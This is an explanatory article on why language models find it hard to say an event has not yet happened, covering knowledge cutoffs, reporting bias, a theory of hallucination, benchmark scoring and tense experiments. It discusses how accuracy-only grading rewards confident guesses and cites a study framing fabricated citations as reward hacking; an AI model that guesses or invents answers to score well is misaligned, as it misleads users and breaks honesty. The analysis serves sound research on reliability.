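# Why language models find it hard to say that an event has not yet happened

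## Past, pending and unknown events: what a correct answer requires

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which this training text contains little or nothing. People use the model for months or years after that date, and some of their questions concern events that have happened since then or have not happened. For example, suppose someone asks a model with a 2025 cutoff "Who won the 2026 men's football World Cup?", first in January 2026 and again in September 2026.

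In January 2026 nobody had won that year's FIFA World Cup. Voice of Sikkim's *Spain Crowned FIFA World Cup 2026 Champions* (2026) gives the tournament's dates as 11 June to 19 July, which fits the 39 days counted by FIFA (2026), football's governing body. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 after extra time in the final, according to NHPR's *Spain is the 2026 World Cup champion* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, and PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). A model asked in September who won should therefore answer "Spain". The same answer in January would have been wrong, because the final had not yet been played.

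Real models are in this position. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model's specification page, gives August 2025 as the end of the training data, 24 November 2025 as the release date, and 24 November 2026 as the earliest retirement date. A user could therefore have asked on both occasions. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, were the same each time. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a given model name stay fixed, although the routing, safety filters and sampling around them can change and cause small differences in behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a second case, with a cutoff of 31 August 2025 (*GPT-5.2*) and an announcement on 11 December (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025).

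A language model gives each possible answer *y* a probability, p(*y* | *x*; θ), where *x* is the prompt and θ is the model's weights. If the user types the same words in January and in September, and nothing else enters the prompt, *x* and θ are unchanged and so are the probabilities. Random sampling may vary the wording from one run to the next, but "Spain" is no more likely after the final than before it. The right answer, however, depends on the date, which is not in the formula. Over Claude Opus 4.5's first year of service, "nobody yet" was correct for about 237 days and "Spain" for the remaining 128.

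### Three dates and four cases

The correct answer depends on the order of three dates: the date of the event, the knowledge cutoff, and the asking date, which is the actual date on which someone asks the question. The developer sets the cutoff before release. Organisers usually publish the event's date well in advance, so a model may have learned it. The asking date moves forward every day, and the model has no access to it unless the prompt or a tool supplies it.

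The table below assumes a model with a cutoff in 2025 and a user who asks in September 2026.

| Case | Question | Best reply without a clock or a search tool | What a trusted date or a search adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event before the cutoff | Who won the 2022 men's World Cup? | Argentina. | Nothing needed. |
| Event between the cutoff and the asking date | Who won the 2026 men's World Cup? | The final was due on 19 July 2026. I have no record of the result. | Date: the final should be over. Search: Spain won. |
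| Event after the asking date | Who won the 2030 men's World Cup? | The tournament is due in 2030. I have no record of a result. | Date: it has not taken place yet. |
| Never scheduled | Who won the 2027 men's World Cup? | There is no men's World Cup in 2027; it comes every four years. | A search can rule out a late change to the calendar. |

The replies for 2026 and 2030 have the same form in the third column, although one tournament is over and the other is years away. The two look alike from the training text alone, which has a schedule and some previews for each but no result. The 2027 question has a different problem, because it will never have an answer. A model can usually spot this error from the four-year cycle without knowing today's date.

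### "Not yet" and "no record"

"I have no record of it" describes a model's knowledge, so it can remain true after an event has happened. For a model whose training text ends in 2025, that statement about the 2026 World Cup was true in both January and September 2026, but "It has not happened" had become false by September. Without a clock or a search tool, the model can only justify saying that it has no record of an event after its cutoff, because its training text would be the same whether or not Spain later won the tournament.

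The rule sounds pedantic when applied strictly to distant events. If asked who won the 2050 World Cup, a model from 2025 could reply "that hasn't happened" and almost certainly be right, since few people will still be using it by then. But that reply relies on an assumption about how long models stay in use, and it is more likely to be wrong the closer the event is to the training cutoff.

An example in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily "I have no record of this event" becomes "this event has not happened". The benchmark uses 1,713 questions about news events to find where models' knowledge ends. One question is about the date the boxer George Foreman died, which was 21 March 2025. Pęzik and colleagues imagine a model replying that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", and call this a reasonable statement given the training data. That seems too generous.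 The training text could support "he was alive when my information ends" or "I have no record of his death", but not a statement about the rest of 2025. A death is not scheduled in advance, so telling the model today's date would not have been enough to correct the reply. The model would have needed to search.

When an event has a scheduled date, a model that can trust what it has been told about today's date can often work out whether the event has happened. If the World Cup final is on 19 July 2026 and today is 15 January 2026, nobody has won, and the model can say so without hedging or looking anything up. It can be less sure once the scheduled date has passed. On 15 September 2026 the final should be over, but organisers do postpone events (the 2020 Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021), and the model can't tell from the date who won. Governments also call early elections, so a model can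 more safely conclude that a World Cup is still to come than that a parliamentary vote is.

The position of the date in the prompt may also matter. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map, distinguishes a date in the system prompt (the instructions that an application places before the conversation) from a date in the question. The first may set the present for the model, while the second may only narrow what the user is asking about. On one group of questions, a system-prompt date after the reform reduced the share of replies that gave only the old map from 6–70% to 0–38% across four recent models. A model that gets no date has to rely on whatever sense of the present it acquired in training, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) finds no clear one in small open models.

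Web search removes the difficulty when the model uses it well. In Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all search the web, and all three named the World Cup winner correctly. But Claude still gave the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone after the iPhone 18 Pro had come out.

### What the question takes for granted

The question "Who won?" contains the assumption that there is a winner, which linguists call a presupposition. A model accepts this presupposition by naming a team, and rejects it by saying that the final has not taken place or that there is no such tournament. The reply "I have no record of the result" does neither, so it can be right on both dates.

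The presupposition is also weak evidence about when the question was asked. Someone curious about a future tournament would more naturally ask who *will* win, so the past tense in "Who won?" makes it more likely that the final is over. A sensible reply can reflect this by saying "if the tournament has finished, it ended after the period my information covers". But the past tense doesn't indicate which team won, and people do ask the question too early, by mistake or to test the model.

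Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know." Over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. A model with a 2025 cutoff would be over-abstaining if it said it didn't know who won the 2022 World Cup. "It hasn't happened yet" also names no winner, but it is a definite answer and can be false. A grader who checks only whether the model avoided inventing a winner will not distinguish this answer from abstention.

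### How a model is made

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model only continues text. Given the World Cup question, it might answer it or write another quiz question.

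Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reply as an assistant by imitating model answers to example questions. In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers, and the model's weights are adjusted to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Anthropic describes the training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in these broad terms, as pretraining followed by "substantial post-training". Developers can include examples of declining in either SFT or preference training. Here, "refusal training" means using such examples to teach a model to decline questions it cannot answer, though the term often refers to declining harmful requests.

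None of these stages gives the model a way to tell the current date, and pretraining does not even require it to register when a text was written. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, pointed out that training generally ignores the dates of documents, so a sentence placing the basketball player LeBron James at the Cavaliers and another placing him at the Lakers appear as conflicting facts instead of successive ones. They put a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of each passage, so that the model learned P(*y* | *x*, *t*; θ), where *t* is the year of the text, instead of P(*y* | *x*; θ). They trained on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested on facts from 2019 and 2020. The dated model scored 22.2 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer, against 19.8 for a model trained on the same articles without dates. The gain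 is modest, and the label helps only if the question includes the right year.

### Why a model may not know its own cutoff

The reply "I have no record of anything after August 2025" assumes that the model can identify where its information ends. Often it can't do so exactly, partly because the end is not a single date. Anthropic's *Models overview* separates the training data cutoff, the last date that the data covers, from the reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Anthropic's pages also give different dates under the same label. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the model pages list February 2025 as the knowledge cutoff, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July.

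Old text in the training data is a further cause. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's version each model predicted best, which they call its effective cutoff. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the training data, where over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. The models tested are small by present standards, but larger collections of web text are prone to the same problem.

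A model also can't simply look up its own cutoff in its training text, because nearly all of that text was written before the model existed and covers only earlier language models, if any. Pęzik and colleagues compared the cutoff each developer declares, the cutoff the model gives when asked, and the date at which its answers to news questions get sharply worse. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the declared cutoff was July 2024, the model's answer was September 2021, and the sharp decline came at September 2023. OpenAI declared a September 2021 cutoff for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the newer model may be repeating a date from training text about the older one, though Pęzik and colleagues did not test this.

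They also found two or more drops in many models and suggest that these reflect separate phases of training. However, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon all show a drop in February 2023, and this shared drop could just as well come from the questions or from web text that all five developers used.

Where a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on U.S. financial facts from after mid-2021, although the model still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the same model's last drop in performance came in September 2023. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023.

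GPT-5 did better on this point, since its accuracy and its claims to know both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff date. Within the period before that, however, its claims were a poor guide to what it could answer. Qian and colleagues gave it several possible values for each fact and listed each value twice, once with a claim to know and once with an admission of guessing. It chose a claim to know for 38% of the facts. When they asked for the values alone, it got 61% right among the facts for which it had admitted guessing, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Choosing from a list is easier than recalling a number, so some of those admissions may have reflected real doubt. Even so, a model's statement that it has no record of an event can be mistaken.

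People outside the company can at least use a model's release date to limit how recent its knowledge could be. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, but not from after its release, provided that the developer leaves the weights alone and the system prompt adds no later information. For Claude Opus 4.5, this uncertainty doesn't affect questions about the 2026 World Cup, since the final came almost eight months after the model's release. It does matter for the Club World Cup final of 13 July 2025, which falls between the model's reliable cutoff in May and the end of its training data in August. The model may have read a few reports of that match, or only the previews.

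## Theory: why a guessed result is learned and rewarded

There are two reasons to expect a model with no record of a result to name a winner rather than say it has no record. People mostly ask and answer "Who won?" after an event, so a model that learns from their writing learns to follow the question with a name. Developers also tend to use tests that give points for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

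The argument about writing rests on research into what people bother to record. The argument about tests is part of a mathematical theory that also shows why pretraining alone leads to some false statements. Neither was developed for pending events, which are scheduled or expected but have not happened when the user asks.

### What people leave unwritten

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in a Google collection based on about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. More neutral phrases such as "entered the race" and "took part in the race" appeared 22,512 times in total. "Won the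 academy award" appeared 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times, although far more people are nominated than win.

The race example compares two past outcomes, so it shows a preference for winners over losers but doesn't compare past events with future ones. The Academy Awards example comes closer to that comparison, because people know the nominees before the ceremony and the winners only afterwards. But writers also mention nominations years later, and the counts don't separate sentences written before the ceremony from those written after it.

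Gordon and Van Durme argued that these gaps arise because people leave out what a reader can already infer and write about what they expect to be of interest. On any given day, an enormous number of events have not happened, and hardly anyone needs to be told so. A football fan in 2025 who knows that the World Cup final is in July 2026 doesn't need an article stating that nobody has won it yet.

People do write that something has not happened when they expected it to. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", from which a reader can learn that dropped glasses often break. By the same reasoning, "the final has not taken place" should appear mostly when a final is late. If so, a model's training text would contain such sentences about postponed events much more often than about events that are not yet due. This extends Gordon and Van Durme's argument,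 and they did not count such sentences.

### What usually follows "Who won?"

Gordon and Van Durme also observed that people put shared beliefs into presuppositions. Someone who says "Both my legs hurt" takes for granted that people have two legs. Their examples are statements, but questions have presuppositions too. "Who won?" presupposes that someone has won, so most people don't write it before the event. Quiz writers have another reason to wait, because they need an answer to print.

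One objection is that the web is full of previews, fixture lists and betting columns, all of which use "will". Almost everything a model with a 2025 cutoff has read about the 2026 World Cup is of this kind.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what comes next, so what usually follows the question "Who won?" matters more than how much of the training text is about past or future events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection has 10,000 pages about World Cups, and 6,000 of them are previews. Suppose also that "Who won?" appears with a reply 200 times, and 196 of those replies (98%) name a team. Although most of the pages are previews, they hardly affect that percentage because they seldom contain the question.

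A model can still learn useful facts from the previews. They give the hosts, the teams that people expect to do well, and the date of the final, which helps a model that also knows today's date. Without today's date, the same previews could make a wrong answer more convincing. Reports on earlier tournaments provide the sentence "X won the World Cup", and previews of the coming one provide a plausible X. Together they can produce a past-result answer, which states an outcome as something that has already occurred.

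The argument therefore implies that models will tend to name a winner, but not how strong that tendency is. Some web pages answer the question with "not yet", such as forum threads where someone has asked too early, and a model might generalise from a few clear examples. Counting verb tenses can help measure the imbalance, but the counts would need to cover what follows the question as well as the text as a whole.

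### Why pretraining produces false statements

The argument so far depends on what people choose to write. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion that doesn't depend on this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they showed that a model can learn to produce plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, even from training text that contains no errors. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

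Their proof starts from the idea that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. A language model gives every text a probability, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by accepting texts above some threshold and rejecting the rest. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

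err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- *m* is the share of the test items that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, against one right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005.
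- δ (delta) measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that clears the threshold and the share of real text that does.

If the classifier got 20% of a birthday test wrong and δ were zero, the model would give a false birthday at least 39% of the time.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the test. All errors are equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of being drawn. If the classifier wrongly accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its chance of being drawn.

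The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. When δ is zero, the texts below the threshold have the same total probability in the model's output as in real text. Valid texts can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, since the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must come from errors.

The bound would be weak if δ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, so training would tend to make that change.

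A large δ lets a model make fewer errors than the bound would otherwise require. For example, a program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it predicts real text very badly. The 2025 paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can reduce errors by making a model worse at imitating its training text.

### Facts that appear only once

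The best-known result in the theory concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as the birthdays of private individuals. Here Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a list. The training text gives that answer with some fixed probability and otherwise says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training then leads to:

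err ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples and *k* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate, *s*, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training, divided by *N*.

If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the full formula implies that a base model trained on 100 million examples should get at least 18% of birthdays wrong when δ is zero. The usual summary gives 20% because it leaves out the correction terms, which come to about 0.02 in this case. With only one million examples, the bound falls to about 8%.

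The singleton rate indicates how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next batch will probably be new. A calibrated model has no data on those birthdays, but it still spreads probability over possible dates. Country capitals appear repeatedly, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound predicts no errors. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

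### How far the proofs cover pending events

These results are theorems, but applying them to the World Cup takes further steps that nobody has proved.

The general bound works for any division of texts into valid ones (V) and errors (E). For a question asked in January 2026, one could put every team's name in E and "nobody has won yet" in V. But the division has to depend only on the question and the reply, and "Spain" moved from E to V on 19 July 2026 while the wording of the question stayed the same. The 2025 paper excludes errors that depend on "latent context", meaning facts outside the prompt. Its example is a user who asks about phones and means landlines. The date of the question seems to be latent context too.

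Fixing the asking date in advance solves only part of this. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, but an article from 2025 saying that nobody has won the 2026 World Cup would count as an error by September 2026.

The result about singletons fits pending events less well. It assumes that the correct name is chosen uniformly at random, but a pending event has no correct name yet, and some football teams are more likely to win than others. After the final there is a correct name, but the theory also assumes that the model is evaluated on the same mix of questions it saw in training. As the months pass, users ask about more events from after the cutoff, and we can't predict how many from the number of singletons in older text. Kalai and colleagues list such a change in the questions as a separate source of error but don't give a bound for it.

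Reporting bias would enter this model through the probability that the training text gives an answer instead of "I don't know". If people nearly always follow "Who won?" with a name, that probability is close to one. The theorem holds for any value, so it is not evidence that people write this way. The value does affect the bound, because only examples that give an answer count towards the singleton rate. A collection with more admissions of ignorance would therefore have a lower guaranteed minimum error rate. This applies to "I don't know", which the theory always treats as valid, but does not automatically apply to "not yet".

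### How grading rewards a guess

The theorems about pretraining describe base models. To explain why errors persist after later training, Kalai and colleagues examine benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose a model assigns the favourite a 30% chance of being marked correct. Naming the favourite earns an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points, while declining earns 0. Even with a 1% chance, naming it earns more on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a higher expected score than declining, provided that every form of declining scores 0 and some other reply scores 1.

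Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which doesn't match its own formula; the *Nature* version has 3.) The guess now scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so declining is better. Any penalty above about 0.43 points would be enough to make this particular guess lose points on average.

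The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error subtracted one point, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so part of its lower accuracy in the first test had come from declining.

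Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten evaluations from popular leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model rates replies out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors should get 5 or 6, so declining may score below a partly invented answer.

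Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still pays whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

### When "not yet" is the right answer

A test can mark "It has not happened yet" as correct. The proof about guessing covers only replies that decline to answer, so it does not apply here. The table gives the average score for three replies under two answer keys. One key has the eventual winner as the correct answer, and the favourite has a 30% chance of winning. The other has "it has not happened yet" as the correct answer.

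| Reply | Winner on the mark sheet, no penalty | Winner on the mark sheet, 3-point penalty | "Not yet" on the mark sheet, no penalty | "Not yet" on the mark sheet, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the favourite | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0 | −3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It has not happened yet" | 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes a strict grader. A grader that treated "it has not happened yet" as declining to answer would give that response 0 instead of −3 in the third column, and perhaps 0 instead of 1 in the last two.

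A model that doesn't know the date can't tell whether the mark sheet has "not yet" or a result as the correct answer. Let *q* be the probability that it has "not yet". With no penalty, "not yet" scores *q* on average and naming the favourite scores 0.3 × (1 − *q*), so "not yet" scores better when *q* is above about 23%. With the 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, "not yet" scores better than "I don't know" only when *q* is above 75%.

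Ordinary scoring can therefore reward a model for saying that something has not happened, even if it gives no credit for expressing uncertainty. But if no question on the test has "not yet" as its correct answer, *q* is zero and the reply never earns a point. Test writers have a reason to leave such questions out, because their answers go out of date. A question about the 2026 final with "not yet" as its correct answer would have needed replacing on 19 July.

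Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias that already rewards a reply other than a confident guess. "I don't know" is often the answer marked correct. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. It gets full marks for refusing to choose. A test made up entirely of pending events could cause the opposite problem, because a model that replied "not yet" to everything, even questions about finished tournaments, would score perfectly on it.

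### From test scores to a model's behaviour

The grading result shows which reply earns the most points, but it doesn't prove that developers train models to give that reply. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so behaviours that raise scores tend to persist. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and a developer can train a model on private tests that penalise errors.

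Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* version added an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". For GPT-5, this check reduced accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost one point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to reject the check even though it prevented many errors.

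Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. All four models did better with the check than without it at every penalty tested. When the stated penalty was zero, the check instead chose the better of the two answers and never declined. With one exception, the models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the check scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

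The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution. It is weaker evidence about pending events, because SimpleQA asks about recorded facts. A consistency check might also miss a guessed World Cup winner, because a model that names the same favourite both times would pass. People who ask a chatbot "Who won?" don't usually say how bad a wrong answer would be, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely set such thresholds.

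*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering anyway, but don't separate them by experiment. The study is presented as a complement to their theory, not a correction. It compares requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply is different.

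An experimenter could make a similar comparison by asking a model with a 2025 cutoff who won the 2026 World Cup, giving today's date as 15 January 2026 in one prompt and 15 September 2026 in another. The model lacks the result both times, but with the January date it has enough information to say that nobody has won yet. If it still named a team with the January date, missing knowledge of the result could not be the whole explanation.

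## Counts of verb tense in training text and in models

If people mostly write about events once they are over, the verb tenses in a model's training text should reflect that, and the model should learn the same pattern. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026), Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University tested a similar idea. They measured which tense a model uses after a given year and compared the result with counts from training text. They also tried prompts that name an event but not its date.

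When a prompt contained the year, the models switched from past tense to present or future tense at roughly the right point. When it contained only the name of an event, they mostly stayed in the past tense, even for events that had not happened when their training text ended.

### The year at which the tense changes

The main test gives a model the words "In [year] there" and records the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" count as past tense. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

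The associative current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future:

associative current year = the smallest *y* for which p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will) after "In *y* there"

For example, with invented numbers, a model might continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were" 93% of the time and with one of the other three verbs 3% of the time. After "In 2030 there", the figures might be 8% and 86%. Somewhere between those years, the other three verbs become more likely than the past tense. If the past tense leads by 50% to 43% for 2022 and trails by 41% to 52% for 2023, the associative current year is 2023.

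Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the test to 13 base models with 1 to 20 billion weights. In every model, the five verbs accounted for over 90% of the probability on average. The associative current year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was too early for eight and was too late for one. Cheng and colleagues' method, which looks for the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on average for the same models.

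The average error of 0.85 years is less impressive than it sounds, because the 13 models have only two cutoff years, 2020 and 2023. Always guessing 2023 would have given an average error of 1.15 years. The test also separates the two groups completely, which is better evidence that it works. Its estimates were 2019 or 2020 for the five models with a 2020 cutoff, and ranged from 2021 to 2024 for the eight with a 2023 cutoff.

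The result doesn't depend on the word "there". Six other templates, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", produced a similar change of tense. The researchers also put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and "The mood is celebratory in [year]", and compared the probabilities of the whole sentences. Both versions became more likely as the year approached the cutoff and much less likely after it. This probably reflects how seldom people mention future years, so this test is weaker evidence about tense than the main one.

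### Counts from the training text

Most developers don't publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text for its OLMo 2 models. It trained them in two stages, first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled the text from each stage and counted tenses in two ways. The strict count included only the exact words "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The loose count included any sentence containing "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then calculated an associative current year from the counts alone, as they would for a model.

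| Source of the associative current year | After or in stage 1 | After or in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 2022 | 2024 |
| Strict count of the text | 2020 | 2024 |
| Loose count of the text | 2017 | 2023 |

All four figures rise between the stages. Within each stage, the models' associative year varied by only two or three years, so the rise seems to come from the change of text and not just from more training. But this is a before-and-after comparison on two models, and nobody retrained a model on text with altered tenses to see whether its associative year would shift too.

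The researchers also compared the full pattern of tenses across the years 1950 to 2050 using cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets of probabilities are closer. The models' cross-entropy with the strict count was 0.34 to 0.36. A baseline that used the overall frequency of each tense and ignored the year did worse by 0.12 to 0.40. Knowing the year therefore helps predict the model's tense, but by the end of stage 2 the advantage over the baseline was at most 0.21 for either count.

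These counts show that training text contains enough present and future tense for a model to learn to write about coming years. So when a model names a winner too early, the reason can't be that it has only seen the past tense. However, the counts cover only sentences that contain a year, and they don't show what usually follows "Who won?".

### How the digits set the tense

Another experiment suggests that the tense depends heavily on the digits of the year. In each of its layers, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in those numbers that controls the tense. They ran the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on two prompts with different years, copied the value along that direction from one run into the other, and checked whether the tense changed to match. They found such a direction at the last token of the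 year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Copying along a random direction gave the matching tense 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where both years called for the same tense anyway.

They then copied values from sums such as "50 * 2 + 1066 is", where the four-digit number isn't a year. This still set the tense correctly more than 90% of the time in five of the early layers. Copying from phrases without a number, such as "In Amsterdam there", never worked more than 46% of the time.

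The early layers seem to react to any number that looks like a year, and later layers narrow this down to actual dates. A prompt such as "During the next World Cup, there" has no such number. To choose the right tense, the model would have to recall the event's date and use it as it uses written digits. The experiment didn't test whether models can do this, but the event prompts come close to testing it.

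### Events named without a year

The test closest to the problem of pending events is in an appendix. Van Adrichem and colleagues wrote 29 prompts that name an event from 2010 to 2028 without giving its year. One prompt, "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there", refers to 2013, and another, "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", refers to 2026. They gave the prompts to the base and supervised fine-tuned (SFT) versions of the two OLMo 2 models and again compared the past-tense verbs with the present and future ones.

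None of the four models showed a clear rise in the probability of "is", "are" and "will" for events near and after the end of 2023, when the training text ends, as they should have if they had recalled each date and used it. The past tense was more likely throughout, even for future events, and by a wider margin after SFT than before. When the prompt gives the year in digits, the same models do switch from the past tense to the present or future, at 2023 or 2024. For example, "In 2026 there" leads to the present or future, while "During the FIFA World Cup hosted jointly by the US, Canada, and Mexico, there" leads to the past.

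We would expect this if models learned to treat a named event as finished. But the test has several weaknesses, and its wording may be the most serious.

Of the 29 prompts, 27 begin with "During" and the other two with "At the time of". People often use these phrases to describe past events, as in "During the strike, there were clashes with police". They also use them to introduce plans, though probably less often, as in "During the World Cup, there will be extra trains". Some of the prompts also state an outcome, such as "the US presidential election campaign won by Trump". A model could therefore give the past tense a higher probability because of the prompt's wording, regardless of what it has learned about the event.

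If the wording strongly favors the past tense, that would explain why the past tense is the most likely in every case. It explains less well why the future tense doesn't become any more likely for later events, unless the effect of the wording is strong enough to hide the effect of the date. A control could test this by adding the year to the same sentence, as in "During the 2026 World Cup, there". The cause would be the missing year if the model then switched to "will", and the wording if it stayed with "were". The paper doesn't report such a control.

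The list also contains few clear cases of future events. Seven of its prompts refer to events after 2023, but one of these, about the election campaign won by Trump, appears twice in identical words, once for 2016 and once for 2024. Another is about the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, which is due to host them in 2028 but also did so in 1932 and 1984, so the past tense is reasonable. A third is about a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, which wasn't on any public calendar in 2023. The other four events had clearly not happened, and the models' training text could have mentioned them in advance: the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, the inauguration of the 47th US president, the 2026 World Cup and the Milan and Cortina Olympics.

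The researchers also did not check whether the models had learned when these events were due. The larger model has 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and it may not have retained the dates. Even if a model prefers the past tense "were" after "there", it could still answer "that hasn't happened yet" when someone asks who won.

### Questions about the most recent event

In a second appendix, Van Adrichem and colleagues examined actual answers to questions about 18 facts that change over time, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. They wrote three versions of each question and counted an answer as current if it was correct at any point in 2023.

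The base models never declined to answer. They gave the current answer only 4% of the time and a real but older one 81% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, they named someone or something that had never held the title. The SFT models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and made up an answer to only 5%. When they did answer, their answers were closer to 2023, and 25% were current.

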